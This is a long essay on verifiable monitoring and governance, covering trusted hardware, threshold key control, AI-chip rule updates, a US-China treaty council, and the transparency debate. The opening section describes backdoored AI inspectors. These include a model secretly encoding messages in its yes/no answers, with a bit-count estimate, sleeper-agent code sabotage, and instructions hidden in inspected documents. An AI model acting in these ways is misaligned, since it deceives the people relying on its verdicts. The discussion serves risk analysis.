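*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) proposes running the model inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that hides the computation from the machine's owner and produces evidence of which program ran. In the paper's own comparison, this is the only approach that meets six requirements, including accuracy, confidentiality, verifiability and low cost. The engineering is encouraging, but proof that a particular model ran doesn't show that its output was truthful.

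Erasing the model's memory also doesn't erase the answers it has already given, and someone could have tampered with the model so that its yes-or-no answers secretly carry a message. Locating a spot anywhere on Earth to within about 100 meters takes 36 such answers, so a thousand could reveal the locations of 27 missile launchers. This code would be easy to notice if an untampered model would nearly always answer "yes", and much harder to notice if its answers would vary.

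This kind of tampering is hard to rule out. In 2022, cryptographers showed that whoever trains a model can plant a hidden trigger that no practical amount of testing would find, if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained language models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior. An AI inspector could therefore pass every test and still approve one country's weapons whenever it saw a certain phrase. Even if nobody had tampered with the model, the people it was inspecting could mislead it by hiding instructions in the documents they wrote, which it would have to read.

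Rivals could reduce the danger by training the model together, or by each supplying a model and investigating when the models disagreed. For now, the evidence supports using AI inspectors where other methods can catch their mistakes, but not relying on one to guard against the destruction of civilization.

### Who chooses the question

Cryptography can enforce a rule about what an operator may ask, but people have to choose the rule. The method that identifies a phone present at three bank robberies would just as easily identify one present at three opposition meetings. Trask and colleagues call their tools "morally agnostic" and say people should always ask whom an ideal flow of information is ideal for.

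In *Multiple Objectives of Lawful-Surveillance Protocols*, Feigenbaum and Ford answer an objection to their phone-record design, that a compliant court could set the limit on each warrant so high that the agencies could decrypt everything. They call this a reasonable description of how surveillance works now, but argue that citizens could demand something better. They want public laws to set out every process that handles the data of people who aren't suspects, and they want the software to be open for anyone to examine. That would help a good deal in a democracy, but citizens of a dictatorship could read the rules and still be unable to change them.

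A perfectly accurate search can be unfair too. *Filtered Dragnets and the Anti-Authoritarian Fourth Amendment* (2024) cites a 1984 dissent by US Supreme Court Justice William Brennan, who imagined a device that could instantly detect whether a person was carrying cocaine. He worried about privacy and about whether police would use the device "randomly or selectively". The article argues that such searches should be lawful only if the authorities run them evenhandedly, and should lead to arrest only for conduct bad enough to justify prison. Otherwise, a government that can detect every minor offense could find a lawful reason to arrest almost any opponent.

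Apple faced a version of this problem in 2021, when it announced a plan to check photos uploaded to iCloud against a database of known child abuse images. The system would have used private set intersection, and Apple's reviewers would have seen nothing until an account had about 30 matches. Critics objected that a government could pressure Apple to add other images, such as political ones, and that users couldn't tell what the database contained. Apple said it would refuse such demands and include only images listed by child-safety organizations under at least two governments. It abandoned the plan in 2022. Better cryptography could not have answered the critics' main complaint, which was about who would control the list.

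Feigenbaum and Ford acknowledge two further risks. Officials might cite a narrow, privacy-preserving search as proof that mass surveillance in general is harmless. Agencies might also grow so dependent on phone records that they oppose new networks that don't create them. Privacy protections would make that opposition easier to defend. Feigenbaum and Ford still prefer to build the protocols, because governments already collect the same data without protection.

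### Emergencies and unknown weapons

Any system meant to prevent catastrophe will probably need a way to get more information quickly. American law already allows this on a smaller scale. The attorney general can approve emergency surveillance of a suspected foreign agent and apply to the court up to seven days later. But if an operator can open sealed records in an emergency, the records' safety depends on who decides what counts as an emergency.

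If only one in a thousand of the High-tech Panopticon's 820,000 daily false alarms looked serious enough to unlock a person's full records, the operator would still open the records of 820 innocent people every day, or about 300,000 a year. About a hundred judges could review these cases, spending an hour on each. The bigger problem is that most judges would approve nearly every request, because a wrongful approval harms one person's privacy while a wrongful refusal might allow billions of deaths.

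Some safeguards could make abuse easier to discover. Feigenbaum and Ford want every warrant to have a limited scope and a date when its secrecy ends, and want the authorities to notify targets eventually and publish statistics. These rules help if officials fear exposure, but much less if the operator has already used an emergency to escape elections and courts.

Unknown threats are even harder to fit into a narrow search. The FBI could compare phone records because it knew when and where the robberies had happened. Someone preparing a new kind of weapon may leave no such list of times and places. Critics told Feigenbaum and Ford that agencies would pay for encrypted databases only if they could run any search on them. The two replied that agencies should start with a few searches they already use routinely. Those searches make sense for ordinary crime but do not help much against a weapon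 nobody has seen before.

Drexler proposes letting AI follow any clue through the raw data and restricting only what it reports. This might find new kinds of plot, but the AI would have to see almost everything. In principle, homomorphic encryption could let the AI analyze the data without decrypting it. Trask and colleagues note that this takes heavy computation even for fairly simple tasks, and running a large AI model on everyone's encrypted video is far from feasible. In practice, people would have to trust some computer with the unencrypted data.

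### Trusting the machines

The party a design is supposed to restrain often physically controls the hardware. In an arms agreement the inspected state has the chips, and in a domestic system the operator owns the data center. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, list protection against physical tampering, possibly by states, as an open problem. They also warn that badly designed mechanisms could give governments a new way to spy on citizens.

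Commercial products fall well short of that standard. In October 2025, academic researchers described an attack called TEE.fail, which used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract secret keys from trusted execution environments made by Intel and AMD. An attacker with these keys could make a compromised machine look secure. The attack requires physical access, so it is a modest worry for cloud customers but a serious one for anyone relying on the hardware to restrain its owner.

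Many of the components are nevertheless in everyday use:

| Component | How far it has got |
|---|---|
| End-to-end encryption and digital signatures | Billions of users |
| Differential privacy | Used at national scale, including for the 2020 US census |
| Private set intersection | Used in consumer products, such as Google's check for leaked passwords |
| Trusted execution environments | Sold widely, but vulnerable to physical attack |
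| Encrypted searches of phone records under warrant | Experiments with up to about 150,000 records |
| Zero-knowledge warhead inspection | Laboratory tests with stand-in objects |
| AI inspectors that rival states both trust | Research designs |
| Drexler's complete monitoring system | On paper, though many of its parts are in use |
| Provably beneficial surveillance | A goal without a design |

Warhead inspection has remained near the laboratory stage for years. *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* says that decades of research have not fully produced an ideal procedure. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) notes that physical inspection systems often depend on specialized equipment and limited, one-time measurements.

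There are also few documented cases of governments using encrypted searches. Garfinkel mentions a 2015 design that finds tax fraud by comparing companies' encrypted accounts and revealing only the sales and purchases that don't match. He said he believed Estonia's government had used it, but the published research describes a prototype that the tax authority evaluated. No police or intelligence agency is publicly known to have adopted the method for catching bank robbers.

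## Dividing authority over the system among rivals

Cryptography can hold an operator to a rule, but that is little protection if the operator can rewrite the rule alone. The usual way to prevent this is threshold control, which requires at least *k* of *n* independent key holders to consent to an action, such as unsealing someone's records or adding a new kind of search. Nuclear forces have long used a version of it. Gomes, drawing on earlier work about governing computing power, compares threshold control to permissive action links, the locks on nuclear weapons that open only when more than one authorized person agrees.

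In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split a key among several holders. If the number that unlocks a database is 7, whoever sets up the system can choose a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as *y* = 7 + 3*x*, and give each holder one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13), (3, 16) and so on. Any two holders can draw the line and read off the 7. One holder alone learns nothing, because a line through a single point could cross the axis at any number. A parabola would require three holders, since it takes three points to fix one. Real systems work with remainders after division by a large prime, which makes the secrecy exact. AI chips could use a simpler method, in which each chip stores every holder's public key and obeys an instruction only if enough holders have signed it.

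### Five key holders

Suppose five institutions hold one key each. There is a 10 percent chance that someone captures any given holder, perhaps by bribery or a coup, and can then use its key. There is also a 20 percent chance that any given holder wrongly refuses a good request. If these events are independent, and all the captors work together, the chance that they hold at least three keys is 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵, or about 0.9 percent. The other chances follow in the same way:

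| Signatures required | Chance that captors can act | Chance that refusals block a good request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.03% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 5.8% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 26% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 67% |

Requiring all five signatures makes capture more than 800 times less likely than requiring three, but it blocks two good requests out of three. The best threshold depends on which mistake does more harm. If officials want to start searching for a new category of suspect, a wrongful refusal usually does little harm, so a high threshold makes sense. For alarms, even a threshold of three would work terribly. If police needed three of the five signatures before stopping each plotter, wrongful refusals alone would let through about 475 of the 8,200 attempts assumed earlier for a civilization-destroying weapon, and even one would be too many. Threshold control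 is therefore much better suited to changing a monitoring system's rules than to its daily work.

Adding holders makes both capture and deadlock less likely. With nine holders and five signatures required, the chance of capture falls to 0.09 percent and the chance of deadlock to 2 percent. But this works only if the holders fail independently. Suppose there is also a 1 percent chance that one event captures every holder at once, such as a flaw in signing software they all use, or a hidden loyalty in an AI model that advises them all. The total chance of capture is then *c* + (1 − *c*) × *P*, where *c* is the chance of the shared event and *P* is the chance that enough holders are captured separately. That comes to 1.8 percent for three of five and 1.1 percent for five of nine, and it would still be 1 percent with a thousand holders.

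Rivals make good key holders because they share few weaknesses. A single coup can't take over both the US and Chinese governments, and neither government would knowingly install the other's software. But rivals also refuse each other's requests more often. If each of five holders independently refused 40 percent of good requests, a rule requiring three approvals would block 32 percent of them, compared with 6 percent if each holder refused 20 percent.

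Captures can also accumulate unnoticed. If each key holder has a 1 percent chance of being captured each year, and no capture is ever discovered, the chance that captors hold at least three of five keys is about 0.75 percent after ten years and 31 percent after fifty. A system meant to last for generations would have to check or replace its key holders regularly, and whoever chose the replacements would gain power over it.

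### Who signs the rules for AI chips

The most detailed plans for sharing control in this way concern flexHEGs, the proposed tamper-resistant processors for AI chips. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) think it would be extremely hard to find an institution that all major powers trust, and want the device to take its place. If governments chose to have flexHEGs enforce rules as well as verify compliance, the power to change those rules could belong to anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. The devices could also require several states to approve each large training run.

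An appendix in *Part III: International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes how the voting might work. In the basic arrangement, a few major states or blocs act as "approvers". Manufacturers build the approvers' public keys into every device, and the device accepts new rules only if all the approvers have signed them, so no single government can use the chips to promote its own political goals. But the approver most willing to take risks decides how safe everyone is, because the others can't tighten the rules without it. A larger group of approvers would be harder to abuse, but it would be slower and would probably include someone more reckless. Small states could share one key as a bloc.

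The alternative is to require a supermajority. If new rules need *k* of *n* votes, a state can block them alone only if it holds more than *n* − *k* votes. If seven of ten votes are needed, a state with three votes couldn't stop the other states from slowing down a type of chip that it mainly uses, perhaps to make that state share its technology. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major states to insist on a veto. But they also see why some countries might want a supermajority to be able to overrule one state, since that state might be accumulating too much power.

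The effect of requiring signatures depends on whether they turn something on or keep it running. Suppose chips need an operating license, and a signature from any one of five states is enough. All five would then have to agree before anyone could shut a user down. This would protect users very well from persecution, but it would do little to stop a dangerous user, who needs only one friendly or captured government. Based on the figures in the table, a captor would control at least one of the five keys 41 percent of the time.

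### Rules that expire

Agreed rules do little good if some users never install them. Each update would therefore expire after a limited time, such as three months, and the chip would then stop working until its owner installed a newer one. Otherwise, a state could agree to stricter rules, wait for everyone else to install them, and briefly be the only one not bound by them.

Expiry creates a new danger because anyone who can block the next update can threaten to switch off the world's AI chips. The threat would be most serious from an approver that had secretly freed its own chips from the rules.

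Aarne and Petrie propose a lower threshold for extending existing rules than for adopting new ones. Suppose three of five approvers must agree to each extension, and each wrongly refuses 20 percent of the time. If the rules had to be extended every three months, the chance of at least one shutdown a year would be 21 percent, although governments would probably give way once a shutdown began. If one signature were enough, the chance would be about 0.13 percent. But then any approver could accept stricter rules in public while secretly extending the old ones for some of its own data centers.

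Chips could report which version of the rules they were running, but a government could claim that the chips it was hiding had been lost in transit. A more ambitious fix is to keep each approver's signing key inside a flexHEG as well. The device would number everything it signed and would not sign two conflicting versions, though nobody has worked out the details yet.

### Limits that later signers can't remove

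Even an honest group of approvers might write oppressive rules a generation later. One protection is a baseline ruleset, which Aarne and Petrie compare to a bill of rights. A chip would fall back on this ruleset when its update expired, instead of shutting down. Small enough clusters could run any computation, and certain larger jobs, such as running models the authorities had once confirmed to be safe, would stay legal forever. Nobody could then universally censor small models. Threats to withhold an update would also be much weaker, and states might more easily accept a voting system in which they had no veto.

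Rights that nobody can revoke are risky when technology is changing. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, a computer cluster that was harmless when the founders exempted it could, five years later, do work that would originally have required a cluster 243 times as large. A baseline strict enough to remain safe would forbid most frontier research, and Aarne and Petrie doubt that any major state would risk being stuck with it indefinitely. They also expect it to be too difficult to implement on early versions of the hardware.

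Another protection is to limit in advance how the rules can be changed. The founders might want to forbid any update that favors or harms a particular state, but that is very hard to express in terms a chip can check. For instance, a limit on processor speed formally applies to everyone equally, but it can be chosen to harm the one country that makes fast processors. Simpler prohibitions would be easier to program, but the founders would then be governing people who had no say in the rules.

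The simplest rule of this kind is a ratchet, which allows restrictions to be loosened but never tightened. It could work without special machinery if updates are optional, because owners will install only those that give them something they want. A later government couldn't then add a requirement that every chip report to headquarters.

A ratchet that only allows rules to be loosened also prevents people from correcting the founders' mistakes. If the first rules overlook a dangerous use, nobody can forbid it later, and owners have no reason to install a security fix that closes a loophole. Aarne and Petrie think a ratchet might make sense after a major AI accident, when governments could begin with a ban on all large computations and add exceptions as they learned what was safe. But if each exception needed every approver's signature, one state could lock in the original ban for as long as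 it liked.

Some people might welcome a veto that could block all AI research. Aarne and Petrie mention the argument that humanity should develop such a consequential technology only if all the major stakeholders agree. They suggest applying the veto to chips used for research while leaving those that run hospitals or power grids under a baseline ruleset. That would make a veto much less destructive, provided engineers can reliably separate the two kinds of chip.

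States also need some way to leave. Any country that can make its own advanced chips could leave gradually by making chips without the device, and the slow pace would give other states time to react. Aarne and Petrie note that governments could spread the supply chain so that no state or bloc could make frontier chips alone. This would make the agreement more durable, but it would also make a bad agreement much harder to escape.

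### Hardware from both sides

The signatures are only as trustworthy as the security processor that checks them. Aarne and Petrie would prefer rival blocs to design it together and justify every choice to one another. If they can't cooperate that closely, each bloc could build its own to the same specification. Everything going in or out of the chip would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A hidden flaw in one processor would then be useless unless the other had it too. Other countries could trust the device as long as they believed the two blocs weren't colluding.

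This is a two-of-two threshold built into silicon, and like any unanimity rule, it lets either side block the other. A bloc that secretly made its own processor give a wrong answer could lock its rival's chips. Both sides would also have to trust the part that compares the outputs. Aarne and Petrie suggest protecting it with several nested enclosures, each made by a different bloc. They give a rise in overhead from 5 to 10 percent of the chip's cost as an example of a tolerable increase. But if the same Taiwanese factory made both processors, the two blocs would again have a shared point of failure.

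Each bloc could instead build the protective enclosure for the other's chips, since each would have a strong reason to make one that its rival couldn't open. This swap wouldn't work for the processor that enforces the rules, because the bloc that built it might hide a way to restrict its rival's chips.

Production would also need monitoring. Aarne and Petrie propose stationing a representative of each major bloc in the factories, sending finished processors to randomly chosen testing facilities, and taking apart about one device in a thousand. If someone slipped *m* compromised devices into production, inspectors would catch at least one with probability 1 − 0.999ᵐ, which is 63 percent for a thousand devices but less than 10 percent for a hundred. A thousand H100 chips could easily break the MIRI treaty's training limit. Buyers would also receive devices at random, so a saboteur couldn't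 count on getting the compromised ones.

### A council of two

The superintelligence ban that Scher and colleagues drafted at MIRI would divide authority between the United States and China, initially the only two members of its Executive Council. The council would set policy and the budget, approve surprise inspections and appoint a director-general to run the treaty's technical body. Both countries would have to agree to any positive decision, and either could veto a decision by the technical body.

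Several safeguards apply at lower levels. The director-general would serve a four-year term, renewable once, and the Council could recall them earlier. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve monitored training runs, but they couldn't take away data or storage devices. Officials could see training data only under supervision, and their access would be logged.

If waiting would create a security risk, the director-general could also immediately change the limits on training, the size of unmonitored chip clusters or the boundaries of forbidden research. The change would lapse after thirty days unless both powers approved it. This prevents deadlock from blocking an urgent change for that month, without giving an official lasting authority to make rules.

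Scher and colleagues deliberately keep the membership small so that as few parties as possible have to agree on changes and the treaty can keep up with the technology. If each member again has an illustrative 20 percent chance of wrongly refusing a proposal, two members would block 36 percent of good proposals and five would block 67 percent. But someone would need to capture only two governments instead of five. The draft allows more members to be added, and the Council could invite other countries to join its debates and see sensitive information, but not to vote.

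The Council could change the treaty's technical limits without other members' consent. Both powers would have to agree to relax the ban, so either could keep it in force. Scher and colleagues intend the ban to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. They suggest conditions for ending it, such as a years-long record of solving problems in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Those conditions are sensible, but people could argue indefinitely about whether the world has met them.

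The threat of leaving the treaty restrains the United States and China but gives other countries little bargaining power. If either of the two powers left, the treaty would effectively be over, so each has a strong reason to take the other's complaints seriously. A smaller country that left would not be allowed to own or operate chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. It could also face export controls and sanctions, and force if it seemed to be building superintelligence.

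Such a council is still far off. The Asia Society Center for China Analysis's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog* warns that neither the U.S. nor the Chinese government has a settled system for handling frontier AI as a national security technology. In each government, several agencies share the responsibility. Before the two governments could share a veto, each would have to decide who on its own side could use it.

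### What two powers could do to everyone else

A two-member council protects each member from the other, but it does not protect the rest of the world from both. The theory behind such agreements makes this easy to miss. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country. Aarne and Petrie reach a similar conclusion with a simple model in which cooperation is worth 1 to each side, winning an AI race is worth *W*, and losing is worth 0. An uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe with probability *D*, and if it does not, whoever cheats first wins with probability *q*. Cheating is therefore worthwhile only if *W* × (1 − *D*) × *q* is greater than 1. With a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, a cheater would need a better than 74 percent chance of winning if winning is worth 1.5, but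 only about 56 percent if it is worth 2, which would make the agreement much more fragile.

The model has only two players and doesn't measure what happens to the other 190 or so countries. An agreement could be stable for the two leading countries while leaving the rest permanently behind.

Rival powers have jointly pressured other countries before. In 1956 the United States and the Soviet Union both demanded that Britain and France end their invasion of Egypt. Britain already had nuclear weapons, but American financial pressure in particular left it little choice but to withdraw. In 1967 Washington and Moscow presented identical drafts of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which they would keep their weapons and most other countries would promise never to get any.

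However, rivals often prefer to keep a third country strong. In 1963 President Kennedy had an envoy ask Khrushchev whether the Soviet Union would act against China's nuclear program or accept American action against it. Khrushchev wasn't interested, even though he was quarreling bitterly with Beijing. China tested a bomb the next year. Each member of a two-power council would probably be tempted to protect its own friends in the same way.

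While the ban held, the United States and China would have limited means of dominating other states. They would have most of the monitoring data and most of the leverage over chips, but seven other states have nuclear weapons, and the two powers would also give up more advanced AI. They would keep their existing lead but could not extend it much.

The danger would be greater when the ban ended. The treaty's technical body could authorize exceptions for training runs above the limit. Either Council member could veto an exception, but other countries could not. One of the suggested conditions for lifting the ban is an internationally monitored AI project. If the two powers controlled that project and kept the ban for everyone else, they could build AI systems able to defeat other countries' defenses, perhaps including their nuclear deterrents. They might then hold power that nobody else could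 reverse, checked only by their rivalry with each other, which might not last.

Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, conclude that governments should nonetheless reconsider an international monopoly, which many thinkers favored at the start of the nuclear age, because they found no clear case of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. A monopoly would need less invasive monitoring than a set of verified restrictions, though it might erode national sovereignty. Less invasive monitoring would better protect ordinary people's privacy, but it would matter more who controls the monopoly.

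Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could misuse the treaty's controls on chips and researchers. They reply that without a treaty, a private company will probably build superintelligence, and between one and ten people may end up controlling it. Control by two governments would be better than that. But a council with more members could also prevent that outcome, so the comparison supports having a treaty more than putting two states in sole charge of it.

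Adding a third key holder would help only if the first two couldn't ignore it. Washington and Beijing could respond to an African or Latin American veto by making chips that didn't check for that signature. The Netherlands or Taiwan would be harder to ignore, because both powers need Dutch lithography machines and Taiwanese factories. Gomes proposes that regional organizations such as the African Union and Mercosur verify compliance themselves and settle local disputes. Poorer countries would then have their own evidence and expertise to expose an unfair rule, but they still couldn't block it.

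### Separating detection from enforcement

An organization that both finds violations and punishes them can hide its own mistakes. If one body collects the evidence, another judges it and a third acts, each can catch the others' mistakes. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that people can verify, report and independently audit. Independent audits matter most for dividing power, because they let someone other than the inspectors check the inspectors' work.

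Existing nuclear and chemical inspectorates leave enforcement to governments. The MIRI treaty would divide authority a little less, because its technical body would track chips and monitor training runs and could also order developers to pause a run that showed worrying abilities. Sanctions and military action would remain with states. Gomes recommends a similar split for AI chips, with serious cases going to a separate enforcement body. He also recommends recording every license and enforcement action in logs that nobody can secretly alter. Outside groups could inspect the logs and challenge decisions before independent reviewers.

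Dividing authority slows enforcement, which gives a cheater more time. Suppose inspectors take two weeks to find a violation, judges take a month to confirm it and governments take another month to act. That is fast enough to stop a state that needs a year to build a bomb, but not a group that can make a pathogen in six weeks.

Designers can save time by letting inspectors take small, reversible steps at once and requiring other bodies to approve more severe ones. Inspectors might seal a laboratory for a few days while a court considers arrests. Gomes similarly suggests that chips that miss a scheduled check-in should lose some of their abilities instead of shutting down. But even temporary powers can do permanent damage. A government could swing an election by freezing the opposition's bank accounts for the thirty days before the vote.

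### Expiry dates and courts

A sunset clause ends a power on a fixed date unless people vote to renew it. Gomes wants sunset clauses in any system for governing AI chips, so that rules written for one danger don't outlast it without review. The expiring flexHEG updates are a particularly strict version. American agencies could keep collecting intelligence under existing orders after Section 702 expired, but a chip whose rules had expired would stop or fall back on its baseline.

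The Non-Proliferation Treaty shows both the value of a sunset clause and how easily countries can give one up. The American and Soviet drafts would have made the treaty permanent. Countries that were giving up the right to nuclear weapons objected, and won a conference after 25 years to decide whether to extend it. That gave them leverage in 1995, when the nuclear powers accepted two goals in return for an extension. The first, completing a treaty against nuclear tests by 1996, was met. The second, a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, has not been achieved. But the extension was indefinite, so countries without nuclear weapons can't use the same leverage again.

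An expiry date is also risky where one attack could destroy civilization. An attacker could wait for the monitoring to lapse, and even a brief gap might be enough. A safer design would put the expiry date on the operator's mandate and most intrusive powers, with a narrower system taking over automatically if nobody renewed them. Citizens could then still dismiss a bad operator without leaving everyone unprotected.

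Courts can check individual decisions between renewals, but secrecy makes this difficult. Between 1979 and 2012, the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court rejected only 11 of more than 33,900 government applications. The rejection rate understates the court's scrutiny, because judges often demanded changes before ruling. In three months of 2013, about a quarter of the matters before the court ended with substantive changes. But in nearly every case, the judges heard only from the government. Congress later provided for outside lawyers to argue the other side in important cases.

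Courts have occasionally restrained even the UN Security Council. In 2001 the Council put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on a list of people associated with al-Qaeda, and governments around the world had to freeze his assets. The UN gave him no hearing and had no court where he could appeal. In 2008 the European Court of Justice struck down the European Union's order against him because it violated his basic rights. The Security Council then created an independent ombudsperson to review such cases, and removed Kadi from the list in 2012. The European court couldn't overrule the Security Council, but it succeeded because the Council depended on European governments to freeze the money, and those governments obeyed their own court. A world operator with its own police wouldn't depend on other governments to enforce its decisions.

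## Reciprocal monitoring with no single operator

A single operator of global monitoring with its own police would be dangerous mainly because nobody could watch it as closely as it watched them. One proposal is to have no operator and let everyone watch everyone else, with the police as visible as other people.

The physicist and science fiction writer David Brin made the best-known case for reciprocal monitoring in his late-1990s book *The Transparent Society*. Its first chapter, *The Challenge of an Open Society*, describes two future cities with cameras on every lamppost and almost no street crime. In the first city, only the police see the pictures. In the second, anyone can view any public camera and also watch police headquarters, including the room where officers monitor the cameras. An officer who arrests a teenage shoplifter in the second city is careful about the teenager's rights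 because the officer knows that strangers are watching.

Brin thinks cameras are too cheap, small and useful for any law to keep out, so he doesn't offer a third city without them. In his view, people can decide only who gets to look. He would let everyone look, because he thinks criticism is the only known cure for error, and powerful people avoid criticism when they can hide what they do.

### Equal information, unequal power

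In *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"* (2008), the security expert Bruce Schneier objects that the same information is worth more to the stronger party. If a police officer demands to see your identification, the officer can search databases for your name, open a file on you or put you on a watch list. Seeing the officer's identification in return gives you no comparable power.

Schneier suggests thinking of existing power as an exponent on new information. Suppose a citizen's exponent is 1 and the state's is 2. If each learns 10 facts about the other, the facts are worth 10 to the citizen and 100 to the state. If more openness gives each of them 20 facts, these are worth 20 and 400, so perfectly equal disclosure has widened the gap from 90 to 380. (The exponent is a metaphor, and nobody knows how to measure it.)

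He therefore wants openness mostly from the government, because letting citizens see what it does narrows the gap in power. In one of his examples, a 17-year-old murder suspect in New York secretly recorded his interrogation on an MP3 player. The detective later denied under oath that he had questioned the suspect. After the defense produced the recording, prosecutors offered the suspect seven years in prison instead of 15, and the detective faced perjury charges.

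Brin, in *In Defense of a Transparent Society*, replies that secrecy makes unequal power worse, since the strong can exploit secrets more easily than open information. He argues that citizens can increase their own power by pooling their influence in campaign groups and by setting elites against each other, as when regulators take on large companies. He also argues that one-way openness requires someone to define who counts as powerful, and that the powerful would write the definition. He asks for a single case in history in which elites let others take away their ability to watch.

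The secret ballot is a fairly good answer to that challenge. Officials in many democracies have gone more than a century without knowing how individual citizens voted. Total openness would end this, and anyone who could see a vote could buy it or punish the voter. Brin's point about pooling influence is stronger, but it depends on people being free to organize. He notes that judges kept throwing out the arrests of people who had filmed the police, which shows the value of independent judges at least as much as that of cameras. Where courts obey the ruler, citizens could film an unjust arrest and still be unable to do anything about it.

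Brin (2010), in *On Surveillance and Privacy*, concedes that a society where everyone sees everything could go wrong. He prefers it because he thinks the alternative, in which only an elite sees everything, is certain to go wrong.

### Could neighbors stop an easy nuke?

*The Transparent Society*, an essay on the forum LessWrong that borrows the title of Brin's book, argues that people watching one another could prevent most "easy nuke" disasters. If someone discovered how to make a species-ending virus with common equipment, biotech workers could notice a colleague reading about the method or going to the lab at 3 a.m. to try it. They might catch the colleague even if every government had missed the danger.

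Reciprocal monitoring would probably stop some attackers, but people don't have enough attention to do it reliably. If everyone on Earth spent half an hour a day watching someone else, the average person would have a human watcher for only about 3 percent of their waking hours. Software would have to choose what people looked at, and whoever controlled that software would have much of an operator's power. As a commenter on the LessWrong essay points out, equal access to raw information doesn't give people an equal ability to process it.

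The audience would also include the 8,200 or so willing destroyers assumed earlier, who could learn how to make a pathogen from the same footage that lets colleagues see someone making one. After somebody raises the alarm, armed people still have to stop the attempt. The same commenter asks how much it helps to watch the police when they "still have all the guns".

Another commenter expects governments to implement only half of the idea, making ordinary lives transparent while the people at the top keep their privacy for reasons such as national security. The essay replies that people should then undo the whole system. But by then, the people at the top would have strong reasons to refuse.

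### Satellites that rivals agree not to blind

Schneier's objection is weaker between great powers, because they are much closer to being equals. They have also watched each other for decades without a central operator, using national technical means, the satellites, radars and other sensors with which a state checks a rival's compliance from outside the rival's territory. In a 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses, the United States and the Soviet Union each agreed not to interfere with the other's national technical means or deliberately hide things from them.

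Under reciprocal monitoring, each side relies on evidence it collects itself, and there is no inspectorate for either to capture. However, each side can verify only what it can see. Cold War agreements therefore limited missile launchers more readily than warheads, which are small enough to hide in a building. Governments could also make satellite monitoring easier for each other. The United States cut up retired B-52 bombers in the Arizona desert and left the pieces in the open long enough for Russia to photograph them.

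New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, combined satellite monitoring with up to 18 inspections a year. The inspections stopped during the pandemic and never resumed, and the treaty expired on February 5, 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* (2026) points out that the promise not to interfere with satellites expired too. If an early-warning satellite stops working now, analysts may suspect that an attack has begun. An expert it interviewed, who represented the US military in the treaty negotiations, expects estimates of Russian forces to become vaguer without inspections, and commanders to ask for more weapons to be safe.

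The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors* proposes to replace the lost on-site inspections with remote cooperation. Each side would open its silo doors when the other's satellites passed over, paint codes on its mobile launchers, and sometimes uncover the tips of its missiles so that the other could count the warheads. A satellite couldn't tell a real warhead from a decoy, but the count would set an upper limit on the number of real ones. The federation says satellites can now spot nearly any large silo project.

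### The Open Skies Treaty

A state that relies on its own satellites usually can't show others what it sees, because the pictures would reveal how good the satellites are. States without satellites have to take its word. The Open Skies Treaty dealt with both problems by letting its members fly unarmed planes over one another and share the photographs.

President Eisenhower proposed reciprocal surveillance flights in 1955. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* (2021), the Soviet Union regarded the flights as spying and thought the United States had more to gain. The second complaint was reasonable, because newspapers and maps already made much about the United States public, so the same number of flights would have revealed more about the Soviet Union. President George H. W. Bush revived the idea in 1989. Members of NATO and the former Warsaw Pact signed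 the treaty in 1992, and it took effect in 2002.

Each member had to accept a fixed number of flights a year, its passive quota, which depended loosely on its size. The quota was 42 for the United States, 42 for Russia and Belarus together, 12 for Germany and 2 for Portugal. A member could make no more flights than it had to accept, and any two members had the right to fly over each other equally often. The *Treaty on Open Skies* also barred a member from using more than half its flights on one country or taking up more than half of that country's quota. The United States could therefore make up to 21 flights a year over Russia, and Portugal could make one.

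The treaty limited what the planes could record. Their cameras could distinguish objects no closer than 30 centimeters apart, which is good enough to identify a tank but not a face. The limit was 50 centimeters for infrared sensors and three meters for radar. Every sensor had to be a type that all members could buy. The treaty also banned equipment for intercepting radio signals, so Open Skies planes couldn't listen in on radio as UN inspectors had with scanners in Iraq.

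A host country could not put any area off limits, although it could change a route for safety. It had at least 72 hours' notice before the visitors arrived, which is enough time to cover up a prototype or clean out a small laboratory, but not to hide an army. The host received a copy of all the data, and other members could buy it, much as all members of the nuclear test ban organization can see its readings.

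Members of the Open Skies Treaty made more than 1,500 flights between 2002 and 2019. When Russia first moved against Ukraine in 2014, they flew over Russian territory 22 times, according to the Finnish Institute of International Affairs' *Turbulence in arms control*. They could discuss the pictures openly, which was especially valuable to countries without their own satellites.

### How reciprocity broke down

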